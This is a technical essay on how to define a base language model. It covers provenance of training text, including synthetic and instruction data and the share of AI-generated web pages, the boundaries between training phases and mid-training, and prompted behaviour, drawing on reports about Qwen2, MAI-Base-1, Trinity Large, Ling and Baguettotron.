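Thinking traces can reveal more of what a teacher model has learned. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to simulate "an expert's in-depth thought process" about each document in a corpus of mathematical and educational web pages. They appended each trace to its document and pretrained new models on the combined text with the ordinary loss. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the output of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, so the effects of that reward passed through two rounds of likelihood training before reaching the new models.

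Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain documents and one on documents with traces. The traces counted toward the 100 billion tokens, so the second model was trained on only about a third as many documents.

| Benchmark | Plain documents | Documents with traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), before SFT | 19.2% | 50.1% |
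| MATH (competition mathematics), before SFT | 9.1% | 21.8% |
| MATH-500, after SFT | 33.8% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition), after SFT | 1.0% | 35.2% |

Both models received the same SFT, on 2 billion tokens of reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first model gained almost nothing on AIME from SFT at this scale, so SFT alone doesn't explain the second model's score. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the teacher's reasoning patterns and how much from having difficult passages explained at greater length. Either way, the second model would not count as a base model under the definition by provenance, even before SFT, because a post-trained model generated all the traces.

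### The practice since Qwen2, and one developer's refusal

Developers were putting instruction data into pretraining before researchers had measured much of its effect. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a corpus of over 7 trillion tokens for Alibaba's open-weight models. They mention in one sentence that it includes "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to improve instruction following and learning from examples in the prompt. They say this is similar to previous Qwen models, so the practice was already routine in mid-2024. They also used earlier Qwen models to filter pretraining text and to write some of it. They give no amounts, and they still describe the base models as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences".

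The Qwen2.5 base models were trained partly on text shaped by the previous generation's post-training. Yang and colleagues had turned the Qwen2 base models into assistants through supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning, which used human preferences. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the largest of those assistants, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and a related mathematics model then generated pretraining data for Qwen2.5, particularly in mathematics, code and general knowledge. Qwen2 assistants also scored and classified the rest of the corpus.

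By 2026, the amount of synthetic text in pretraining varied as widely as it does between Olmo 3 and Trinity Large, and some developers had begun writing pretraining documents to instil safe dispositions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), by contrast, describes a reasoning model whose base, MAI-Base-1, was trained without any text that the developers had asked a language model to write. MAI-Base-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens in pretraining and 3.55 trillion in mid-training. The mid-training text was selected from the pretraining corpus, so it added no new sources. Microsoft AI also avoided all open training datasets and excluded sites such as Hugging Face, where most SFT datasets are published. It argues that a model gains abilities faster by imitating another model, but that those abilities are less steerable and less robust in long reinforcement learning runs.

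Language models still filtered the corpus. In the filtering formula, they set w(x) throughout, but the text came from h(x). One model marked each section of scientific web pages as keep or remove and could not add text. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored web pages about code, using a prompt that Microsoft AI had tuned against some 2,000 human labels. A quality model discarded the lowest-rated 70% of ordinary English pages.

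Whether h(x) was entirely human is less certain. Microsoft AI scored web pages with its own detector of AI-generated content, inspected the results by hand, and removed domains with large amounts of it. But web text outside science and mathematics was only 15% of the pretraining mix, while code was 55%. Most of the code came from public GitHub repositories as of June 2025, when programmers had been using AI coding assistants for about three years. The appendix on GitHub data lists filters for generated code, but these identify, by name, files that ordinary software tools produce, such as TypeScript declarations. It lists no filter for code written by a language model. Microsoft AI also took the most recent 10,000 commits (recorded changes) from each repository, which favours the years when assistants were common.

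MAI-Base-1 also complicates the definition of a base model by its training objective. In its commit data, the files as they stood before a change are masked from the loss, so the model learns to predict only the change. Commits are the largest part of the code corpus, at about 4.5 trillion tokens before repetition. MAI-Base-1 therefore learned a large part of its pretraining data with a mask like the one in SFT, even though its provenance policy is unusually strict.

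Avoiding synthetic data did not noticeably make MAI-Base-1 worse at predicting text. On four private test sets covering code, question answering, science and mathematics, it had a lower loss per byte than the base models of DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and a slightly higher loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is considerably larger. Microsoft AI ran these tests itself, and the code set was its own training software, so the habits of the company's programmers may have given MAI-Base-1 some advantage there.

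### Whether a recent crawl can still be human text

A developer who wants only human text has to deal with AI-generated text on the web. The most careful measurement of it so far is by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most pretraining corpora. The snapshots were taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and looked for text that a language model had written or edited.

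Detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a share p of pages contains AI text, and a detector flags a fraction s of those pages and a fraction e of human ones, the share it flags is

f = s · p + e · (1 − p)

Visokay and colleagues estimated s from collections of text with known authorship and e mainly from snapshots made before 2022, when there was little AI text to find. They let these rates differ by language and, for false alarms, also by text length, type of domain and how well linked the domain is. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones. These are their corrected estimates for August 2026:

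| Pages in the crawl | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .org domains | 14.6% |
| .edu domains | 6.1% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |
| Most-linked domains (top 0.001%) | 11.6% |
| Least-linked domains (bottom 90%) | 27.5% |

The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The absolute levels are less reliable than the growth. For 2019, before any chatbot was in wide use, the same method gives a share of between 0.8 and 4.9%, depending on how well linked the domain is, and much of that is presumably error that the correction did not remove. The rise of 21.7 points since December 2021 is harder to attribute to error.

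*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used one of the same detectors but found a much lower share, with significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues point out that this is the uncorrected share of flagged pages, but the correction alone can hardly explain the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, which is a fair estimate of e. With f at 10% and p at 32.8%, the formula then gives s = 28%, so the detector would have to miss nearly three quarters of the AI text. Some of the difference probably comes from what the two teams counted, because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text, which were over 40% of all captures.

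The share is higher among new pages because an archive also includes older pages that are still online. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center flagged over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure is uncertain because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's method notes. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the marketing firm Graphite analyzed 65,000 web addresses and found that new AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024. The two have been roughly equal since. For individual platforms, *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 40% for articles on Medium and Quora.

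This text passes on at least the assistants' style. Among dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found about twice as many em dashes per word in early 2026 as in early 2023, and nearly three times as many sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". People may also have picked up these habits from chatbots, but a model trained on the pages learns them either way.

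Even an accurate filter leaves some AI text in the data. If a developer starts with the English-only pages of August 2026 and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly removes 1% of human ones, about 4.7% of the remaining pages will still contain AI text. To reduce that share to 0.24%, the proportion of instruction data and thinking traces in the training of Olmo 3's 7B model, the detector would have to catch about 99.5% of AI pages. This compares only quantity, because most of the leftover text is articles and product pages rather than dialogues. A quality filter might even raise the proportion of AI text if it favours pages that read like an assistant's explanations.

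A developer can still use snapshots from before November 2022, but the model will know nothing about later events. University and government sites are another option, though a limited one. Microsoft AI's web crawl ended in September 2025. At the growth rate that Visokay and colleagues give, roughly 16% of pages would have contained AI text by then. Removing the worst domains lowers that figure by an unknown amount, but leaves AI-written pages on sites that also publish human writing. A recent general crawl can therefore be mostly human text, but nobody can guarantee with current detectors that all of it is.

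### How much counts, and whether purpose matters

If training on any model-written text disqualified a model from being a base model, hardly any model trained on a recent crawl would qualify, and the term would mostly describe models from before 2023. Setting a maximum share of model-written text seems more practical, but the total share doesn't reliably indicate what a model learns from that text.

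Suppose a fraction α of training documents comes from an assistant. After reading some opening c, an ideal student continues as the assistant would with weight

α · q(c) / (α · q(c) + (1 − α) · h(c))

where q(c) and h(c) are the frequencies of that opening in the assistant's documents and in human ones. Let α be 0.24%. If the opening is equally common in both, the assistant's style gets a weight of 0.24%, which nobody would notice. If the opening is a thousand times more common in the assistant's documents, as a request followed by a blank line and a reply might be, the weight is 71%. A tiny dose can thus determine what the model does in the one format that a user is likely to try, and have almost no effect on how it continues a newspaper article.

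A rough test by Cheng and colleagues indicates that less than 1% of the training data could visibly change how a small model answered. Besides their main model, they trained one on raw web text plus only the reading-comprehension datasets used to tune the generator. Those datasets held 0.2 billion tokens and were repeated four times in a run of 100 billion, making up about 0.8% of it. Accuracy on an easy science test rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, over half the gain of the full method, which reached 54.8%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 46.8%. That fall may mean little, since always answering yes would score about 62%, and no model of 500 million parameters did better than that.

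People had written those questions and answers, which exposes another weakness in the definition. It combines authorship with purpose, and the two can come apart:

| | Written for other purposes | Written to train or test models |
|---|---|---|
| By people | Forum threads, textbooks | Contractors' demonstrations for InstructGPT, reading-comprehension questions |
| By language models | Product descriptions, chats that users posted online | Quiz items, thinking traces |

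Only the data in the top left cell is clearly base-model data. If the test is who wrote the text, the InstructGPT demonstrations also count as base-model data, because people wrote them. A posted conversation with ChatGPT counts if the test is instead why the text was written, because nobody wrote it to train a model, even though it shows an assistant's behaviour more completely than any quiz item.

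Each half of the definition suits a different use. Someone studying how people write needs to know whether a person wrote the text, and has reason to worry about AI-written product descriptions. To test whether a network can learn to follow instructions without being shown how, a researcher needs to exclude demonstrations, whoever wrote them. The label "no synthetic data" is not enough for either purpose, because it usually refers only to text that the developer generated on purpose.

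### What an outsider can check

For most models, outsiders can rely only on the developer's account of where the training text came from. Yang and colleagues say that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data, but they don't say how much, where it came from or when it was used. Microsoft AI is much more forthcoming about its methods, but its detector is proprietary, and it withholds the full list of datasets and providers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Readers can find gaps in the account, such as the missing filter for AI-written code, but they can't determine what entered the training data as a result.

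Anyone can count the quiz items and thinking traces in Olmo 3's published data. To identify which of its web pages are machine-written, an outsider has to use detectors, as the developer would.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Ai2 that connects a model's output with its training text. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter assistant, including the mid-training and post-training data. It uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool looks up where the phrase would fall in this order and compares it with the entries on either side. It repeats this from every token of the response and keeps each matching stretch that isn't part of a longer one.

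Most of these matches are common, so the program multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. The number of stretches it keeps is capped at 5% of the number of tokens in the response, which is 23 for a response of 458 tokens, the average in the test. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how many words they share with the conversation. The search took about 4.5 seconds on average.

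In one example, the model solved a competition problem that required counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMoTrace found the line with that calculation, word for word, in the post-training data. The match shows at which stage, and from which dataset, the model could have learned the wording. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. A model trained on similar calculations might have written the same line without it.

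Verbatim search reveals least about the style a student model picks up from its teacher. A model could learn from a million thinking traces to stop and check its work without repeating any sentence from them. The tool also cannot identify who wrote a web page it finds, and it needs the complete training data, so only the companies that built Qwen2 and MAI-Thinking-1 could use it on those models. Even for Olmo 3, text can be traced only as far back as the teacher models. Ai2 publishes the questions that GPT-4o mini wrote, but only OpenAI knows which demonstrations and rewards shaped that model.

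## Training phase: where pretraining is said to end

When the loss and the source of the text don't clearly distinguish a base model from a post-trained one, people usually rely on the developer's account of the training phases. Defined by phase, a base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, and a post-trained model is any later checkpoint of the same network. Chan and colleagues use this definition, which lets researchers classify a model without reading training scripts or tracing documents. But developers with similar training runs put the end of pretraining in different places, so the definition can classify similar models differently.

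### Phases as pairs of data and objective

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define what a phase is. They describe training as a sequence of pairs,

(D₀, J₀), (D₁, J₁), …, (D_N, J_N)

where Dᵢ is the data of phase i and Jᵢ its objective. Each phase starts from the weights that the previous one produced. In the simplest case there are two, pretraining and then post-training on a target dataset, and mid-training is any phase between them. Liu and colleagues add that its data is usually more specialised than the pretraining corpus, that it keeps some general text in the mix, and that it falls between the other two in size:

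|D_pre| > |D_mid| > |D_target|

If the developer drops the general text entirely, the paper calls the phase continued pretraining. This is a working definition, because the term has no standard one. In the models the paper cites, mid-training takes 2% to 20% of the whole run.

The notation shows that the definition doesn't settle how to count phases when the data mix changes gradually. Raising the share of code from 10% to 30% in one step creates two phases, but raising it one percentage point at a time could count as twenty-one phases or as a single phase with a changing mix. The training objective doesn't help to separate phases either, because mid-training keeps the pretraining loss and SFT may keep it too. Liu and colleagues, for example, apply the loss to the whole text for two of their four fine-tuning datasets.

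Their experiments don't meet the size condition either. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens each, mostly web text. Code enters the mix after 12.6 billion tokens and apparently stays until the end, so the "mid-training" phase is about nine times as long as the pretraining before it. The mathematics phase starts at 42 billion tokens and is about twice as long as what precedes it. This doesn't weaken the experiments, but it means that researchers who set out to define mid-training used the word for most of a run.

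### What changes at a boundary

A new training phase may differ from the one before it in data, loss, learning rate, number of tokens and position in the run, and it may start with a reset optimiser. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives enough settings to compare these changes with the names of the phases.

| Stage of Trinity Large | Learning rate, relative to its peak |
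|---|---|
| Most of pretraining | Rises to the peak over 2,000 steps, then stays there |
| End of pretraining | Falls to 1/10 |
| Context extension | Falls from 1/10 to 1/20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Rises to 1/10, then falls to zero |

The largest lasting drop in the learning rate occurs during pretraining. SFT then begins by raising the rate back to its value at the end of pretraining, so its early updates are about as large as the last pretraining updates. A restart of the learning rate doesn't reliably mark a new phase either. For two smaller Trinity models, Arcee lowered the rate to zero at the end of pretraining and raised it again for context extension. For Trinity Large, it let the rate keep falling through the same transition.

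Phases differ enormously in token count, but the difference is one of degree. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens before context extension and about 117 billion during it, which is 0.7% as many. When text appears in training matters because each update starts from the weights that earlier text produced and can overwrite part of what they encode. No later phase can overwrite what the model learns in the last one.

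The optimiser's state is the most physical of the four, since it consists of numbers stored next to the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. In a continuous run, these averages carry over from one phase to the next. Someone who downloads a released checkpoint usually gets only the weights and has to start the averages from zero. But any effect of this reset comes early in the new phase, because the old averages decay quickly. Liu and colleagues train for about 61,000 steps and multiply the average of squares by 0.95 at each step, so only 0.6% of its old value remains after 100 steps.

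### Which checkpoint gets the name

In early 2026, Arcee AI released three checkpoints from a single training run. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the model after 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate falls. Trinity-Large-Base is the model after all 17 trillion, and Trinity-Large-Preview is a lightly post-trained version that can hold a conversation. The announcement, *Trinity Large*, recommends TrueBase to researchers who want to know what a model learned "from the data alone" because, it says, most releases labelled "base" contain some instruction data.

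The scores come from the technical report and Arcee AI's model cards for *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and *Trinity-Large-Base*. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond is a small set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | TrueBase | Base | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| MATH-500 | 48.2 | 65.2 | not reported |
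| GSM8K | 80.4 | 91.4 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 81.0 | 83.3 | not reported |

On MMLU-Pro, the difference between the two base models (14.4 points) is larger than that between Base and the chat model (9.2). On GPQA Diamond, it is much smaller. Arcee tested Preview with a separate suite for instruction-tuned models, so the last column is only roughly comparable. The first two columns are more comparable, but they don't isolate the effect of annealing, because Base was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens and a richer mix of mathematics and code.

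Arcee's claim that TrueBase contains no instruction data depends on what counts as instruction data. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, DatologyAI produced the 8 trillion-odd synthetic tokens for Trinity Large partly by turning web pages into question-answer pairs. The full data mix had 20 trillion tokens in three phases, with 7 trillion in the second and third combined. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, at least a trillion tokens of it must have been in the first phase, which is the one TrueBase was trained on. TrueBase therefore probably learned from model-written questions and answers, though perhaps not from anything resembling a chat.

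For Base, the claim is harder to defend. Its model card also gives "None" for instruction data and describes the checkpoint as including context extension. Sirovatka and colleagues list FLAN among the ingredients of context extension, and they say that they included this sort of data to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. (The card is not a reliable guide on this point, since its list of limitations rules out any training on contexts beyond 8,000 tokens.)

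Arcee's documents differ on where the first phase ended. The announcement divides the 17 trillion tokens into phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion, which would put TrueBase exactly at the end of the first phase. The technical report instead describes sampling in the ratio 13:4:3. By that ratio, the first phase would have lasted about 11 trillion tokens, and TrueBase would come from shortly before its end.

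Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, published three checkpoints for each of two models in August 2026. According to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026), a user had asked for a base version of Ling-3.0-tiny, a 7.9-billion-parameter model, because a small model without post-training would suit researchers with little money for reinforcement learning. Ant responded with one checkpoint from after pretraining, one from after mid-training, and a merged one. All three have "base" in their names, but only the merged one is called simply Ling-3.0-tiny-base.

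No training separates Ant's second checkpoint from its third. Ant kept the learning rate from decaying and instead took a weighted average of several checkpoints. To see why this can replace annealing, let u₁ be the total change in the weights up to the first of four saved checkpoints, and u₂, u₃ and u₄ the changes between successive ones. If θ₀ is the starting point, the plain average of the four is

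θ₀ + u₁ + ¾u₂ + ½u₃ + ¼u₄

Later updates contribute less, as they would if the learning rate had been falling. The match is only approximate, because a model trained at a lower rate would have passed through different weights and had different gradients. But the developer can try several decay curves afterwards without training again. This form of annealing is a calculation on saved files, so the phase that produces the official base model uses no data or objective.

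Other developers use the same words for quite different steps. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on 6.3 trillion tokens of broad text and then on 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code. It counts both phases as pretraining, although the second fits most descriptions of mid-training apart from its length. For Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues use both "pretraining" and "mid-training" for the same three phases. Ant made *Ling-2.6-flash-base*, a "base checkpoint", from the finished base model of an earlier generation by changing its architecture, continuing pretraining and adding mid-training on long texts.

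The boundary between midtraining and SFT is also unclear. In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on educational web pages, then trained them on 568,000 examples from SmolTalk (a set of chatbot conversations), MMLU and GSM8K before running the benchmarks. They call the second step "supervised midtraining", although no later training phase followed it. In *It's All Training* (2026), the French start-up PleIAs and its academic partners also trained on SmolTalk conversations and MMLU questions after web pretraining, but they call this step post-training.

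These differences make models hard to sort into categories. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, ran a leaderboard that labelled each entry by type. In the thread *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, a user named djstrong asked whether Qwen's base models belonged among the pretrained ones, since their scores were unusually high and their files included a chat template. Another user pointed out that they scored around 40 on IFEval, where other base models scored about 15. The template is weak evidence of further training, because developers often ship the same tokenizer files with every version of a model. The IFEval score is better evidence that the models had learned to follow instructions, but it doesn't show when they learned. Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data, so they could have learned during pretraining, and both sides could be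 right. The leaderboard's staff said they had asked Qwen's developers, but the thread contains no reply.

### Whether timing has effects of its own

If a model learned the same thing from a text whenever it came, the names of the phases would matter only for bookkeeping. Liu and colleagues tested this with models small enough to train many times. They pretrained on C4, a standard web corpus, and replaced part of it with specialised data from some point onwards. Control models continued on C4 alone for the same number of tokens. Then they fine-tuned all of them and measured the loss on new examples of the same kind. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs of fine-tuning:

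| Specialised data (share of the mix) | Python code | School mathematics | Dialogues | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code (20%) | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Mathematics (12%) | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| FLAN instructions (5%) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |

Code and mathematics data each lowered the loss in their own domain. The drop of 0.286 on Python means that the model gave the correct next token about a third more probability on average. Once every model had gone through the same fine-tuning, the roughly 2 billion tokens of FLAN instructions made almost no difference, even on dialogues, which are the closest data here to assistant training. This doesn't contradict the gains that Cheng and colleagues and Ai2 found from instruction data, because they mostly tested models before fine-tuning, and on benchmark scores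 rather than loss.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit as a shorter distance for fine-tuning to cover. Write J_P for the loss on pretraining text, J_T for the loss on the fine-tuning data, η for the step size, and θ₀ for the weights at the start of fine-tuning. For plain gradient descent with small steps, they show that

rise in J_P ≤ −η · Σₖ ⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + η · L_P · (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

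The left side measures how much general ability the model forgets. When steps that improve the model on the new data also tend to improve it on web text, the sum is positive and reduces the forgetting. In the last term, J_T* is the lowest loss the model could reach on the new data, and L_P limits how quickly the gradient of J_P can change. If a model has already trained on similar data, its starting loss on the new data, J_T(θ₀), is lower, and so is this part of the bound.

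The formula gives only an upper limit, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that its assumptions hold throughout the training of a large model. Their measurements partly fit it. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on web text was 3.018 with mathematics in the mix and 3.134 without it. After fine-tuning on Python, including code in the mix made a difference of only 0.005.

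In a further experiment on the two smallest models, Liu and colleagues introduced code at different points between 12 and 105 billion tokens into training, at 10% to 80% of the mix. Starting early with 80% code gave the best result, but when code was introduced at 105 billion tokens, 80% did considerably worse than 10%. Extra code did not make up for a late start. Results worsened from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion, even though the total code in those runs works out at about 9, 13 and 13 billion tokens.

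Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less plastic, meaning less able to reorganise itself around new material, as training goes on. Their learning rate schedule could explain part of the effect more simply. The rate follows a cosine curve, and by my calculation from their settings it is near its peak at 12.6 billion tokens, a third of the peak by 84 billion, and a tenth by 105 billion. Code added late was therefore learned through smaller updates. That would explain why it helped less, but it less easily explains why a large amount of late code did worse than a small amount. Running the experiment with a constant learning rate would separate the two explanations.

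The same problem affects the finding that mid-training beats continued pretraining. The 160-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.134 on Python when code made up 20% of the mix starting at 12.6 billion tokens, and 2.219 when code made up the whole mix starting at 83 billion. The second run had a higher loss despite having about twice as much code, but the runs differed in both when the code began and whether web text continued alongside it.

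In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) recommends that developers start training for reasoning early. He trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC and gave them a puzzle of seven short sentences. The puzzle lists three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which use the standard architecture, scored about 50%, and every other model stayed within 5 points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences removed most of the Transformers' advantage.

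Allen-Zhu concludes that simple reasoning examples should enter the data well before the first trillion tokens. His 64 runs don't test that advice, because none compares adding reasoning data early with adding it late. They show that a large amount of good web text, much of it rewritten by language models, didn't teach this kind of reasoning. His argument about timing rests on his earlier experiments. In one, a model was pretrained only on error-free solutions and then trained to correct errors in a later phase. Updating a small set of added weights wasn't enough, and updating all the weights worked only if the later phase lasted about as long as pretraining.

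Allen-Zhu would call such a long phase continued pretraining rather than post-training. That naming makes the claim that post-training cannot teach a missing skill nearly true by definition, since any phase long enough to succeed gets another name. Labels aside, he found that adding the skill later took a great deal of training. This is still useful to developers, because including the relevant data early may take less training.

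Late training is enough for some behaviors. Shi and colleagues got Llama 2 to answer like an assistant by training it on a thousand dialogues after 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. On this evidence, early practice matters most for skills that the existing weights barely support, and least for formats and manners that the model can already produce. Wang and colleagues' large gains on competition mathematics are consistent with this, but their model also trained on far more reasoning text in total than the control did. A clean test of timing would keep the documents, number of repetitions and learning rate the same, and change only when the documents appear in training.

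### A model with only one phase

PleIAs and its partners removed the boundary altogether by training a family of models, most of them called Baguettotron, on the SYNTH corpus with no later SFT or reinforcement learning. *It's All Training* describes the corpus, which contains nearly 80 billion tokens in eight languages and was generated mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Compared with FineInstructions, SYNTH adds reasoning traces, several kinds of task, and examples of declining to answer.

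To generate the data, the developers first fine-tuned two helper models on examples from a leading commercial-scale model. The first helper writes about 100 questions on each passage. For each question, the developers gave it randomly chosen requirements for six properties, including question type, language and the sort of person asking, because a single model with rotating prompts kept producing the same few phrasings. The second helper takes the question, the original passage and a closely related one, and writes a reasoning trace followed by an answer. The traces use a compact notation, with special tokens for steps such as marking a claim as uncertain or checking a result. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing, multiple-choice questions and answering from retrieved documents.

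One of the six properties is what the answer should do. For 20% of the questions, it should refuse, correct a mistake in the question, or hedge, so the helper writes absurd, ambiguous or unanswerable questions that call for these responses. These are mostly refusals to invent a fact rather than safety refusals. The developers included them because every other question comes with a confident answer from an encyclopaedia, and a model trained only on those would learn to answer every question confidently.

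For the main comparison, the developers trained three 594-million-parameter models with the same architecture, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Each model trained on the equivalent of roughly 155 billion tokens, or about 2 passes over SYNTH, 17 over Wikipedia and just over 1 over the PDFs. The two models trained on ordinary documents could not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the developers post-trained them for three passes on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions, which added 0.2% to their computation.

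Even then, the SYNTH model averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tasks, 16 to 17 points ahead of the other two models, and 24.3% on eight open-ended tasks, 11 to 14 points ahead. The other two therefore averaged around 25% on multiple choice. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, they got 24.0% and 25.6%.

The comparison supports the developers' claim that a model pretrained on web data needs a second stage before it will follow an answer format, while one pretrained on SYNTH does not. It is weaker evidence about which corpus teaches more. The SYNTH model was trained to answer questions throughout, including multiple-choice ones, while the other models got only brief training in answering at the end. A model can score near chance because it lacks the knowledge or because it still hasn't learned how to give the answers. Converting the same Wikipedia text and PDFs into questions, as Patel and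 colleagues did with their web documents, would make a better control.

The reasoning traces explain little of the lead. A model trained on SYNTH without the traces scored 41.8% on multiple choice and 22.0% on open-ended tasks. Scores fell mainly on truthfulness and nuclear engineering questions, by 9 to 10 points each.

Each run had a single training stage, but the learning rate fell linearly to 0.2% of its peak over the last sixth of the run. By Liu and colleagues' definition, this was one phase because the data and the objective stayed the same. A developer who defines phases by the learning rate would count the decay as a second phase.

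Baguettotron is a base model if "base model" means the checkpoint at the end of the first training phase. Chan and colleagues define post-training by a method's purpose, and by that definition Baguettotron is a post-trained model from its first update. The two definitions never conflicted while methods with that purpose were used only after the first phase.

"Base" also has a relative sense, meaning the checkpoint that another model starts from. Hugging Face's model cards have a field for this, and Arcee AI entered TrueBase in that field on the card for Trinity-Large-Base. In this sense, Baguettotron becomes a base model as soon as someone fine-tunes it, whatever it can already do.

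Researchers can always apply the relative sense, but it doesn't give them the comparison that base models used to provide. A researcher who doubts that Trinity-Large-Base is free of instruction data can go back to TrueBase, which at least predates the later phases. Baguettotron's earlier checkpoints have only had less training on the same mixture of questions, traces and refusals. To find out what the network would have been like without that material, a researcher has to train another model on different text, and the two models will then also differ in factual knowledge.

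## Observable behaviour: what a base model does when prompted

Baguettotron answers questions even though no second training phase taught it to, so anyone judging it by its output alone would take it for a post-trained model. If the two types are defined by behaviour, a base model continues the text it receives, while a post-trained model responds to it. Anyone who can prompt a model can apply this definition without seeing its training records.

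A precise version has to specify the prompt. Take n plain requests, such as one for three uses of vinegar, and give the model each of them without examples and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that often open a chat. For each output y, a judge records J = 1 if y responds to the request x, and J = 0 if it does something else, such as adding more requests to a list. The answering rate is

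A = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(xᵢ, yᵢ)

By this definition, the rate should be close to 0 for a base model and close to 1 for a post-trained one. It also depends on the prompt layout, the sampling method, and the judge, so two people can get very different rates from the same weights.

### Default behaviour and what a prompt can draw out

Base models could always answer questions if the prompt made an answer the likely continuation. Given a bare request, an ideal text predictor has to guess what sort of document it comes from. Suppose we put an example e before the request x, in which someone asks for something and gets a good reply. By Bayes' rule, this changes the odds that x will get a reply too:

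odds(reply | e, x) = odds(reply | x) · p(e | x, reply) / p(e | x, no reply)

Suppose the odds that a base model replies to a request are 1 to 50 when the prompt contains no examples. If an example of an answered request is 8 times as common in documents where the request gets a reply as in documents where it doesn't, adding three independent examples to the prompt multiplies the odds by 8³ = 512. The chance of a reply rises from 2% to 91%, with no change to the weights.

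Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced URIAL in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). The method places a system prompt and three fixed examples of an assistant's answers before every request. With that prompt, some base models did about as well as their fine-tuned versions on the researchers' own tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later found that URIAL still fell short of instruction tuning on an established chat benchmark, especially with stronger base models (*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, 2024).

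The definition has to count only default behaviour, because if it counted everything a prompt can draw out, GPT-3 would have been a post-trained model from the start. But no prompt layout is entirely neutral. Putting "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it adds no example, but it gives the model a lot of information about what kind of document this is.

Changing the default takes very little training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on responses without the requests. For a prompt P and response R, ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowers −log p(R | P), whereas this method lowers −log p(R). The training data didn't pair responses with requests, but the models then followed instructions, so they must have learned to match the two in pretraining.

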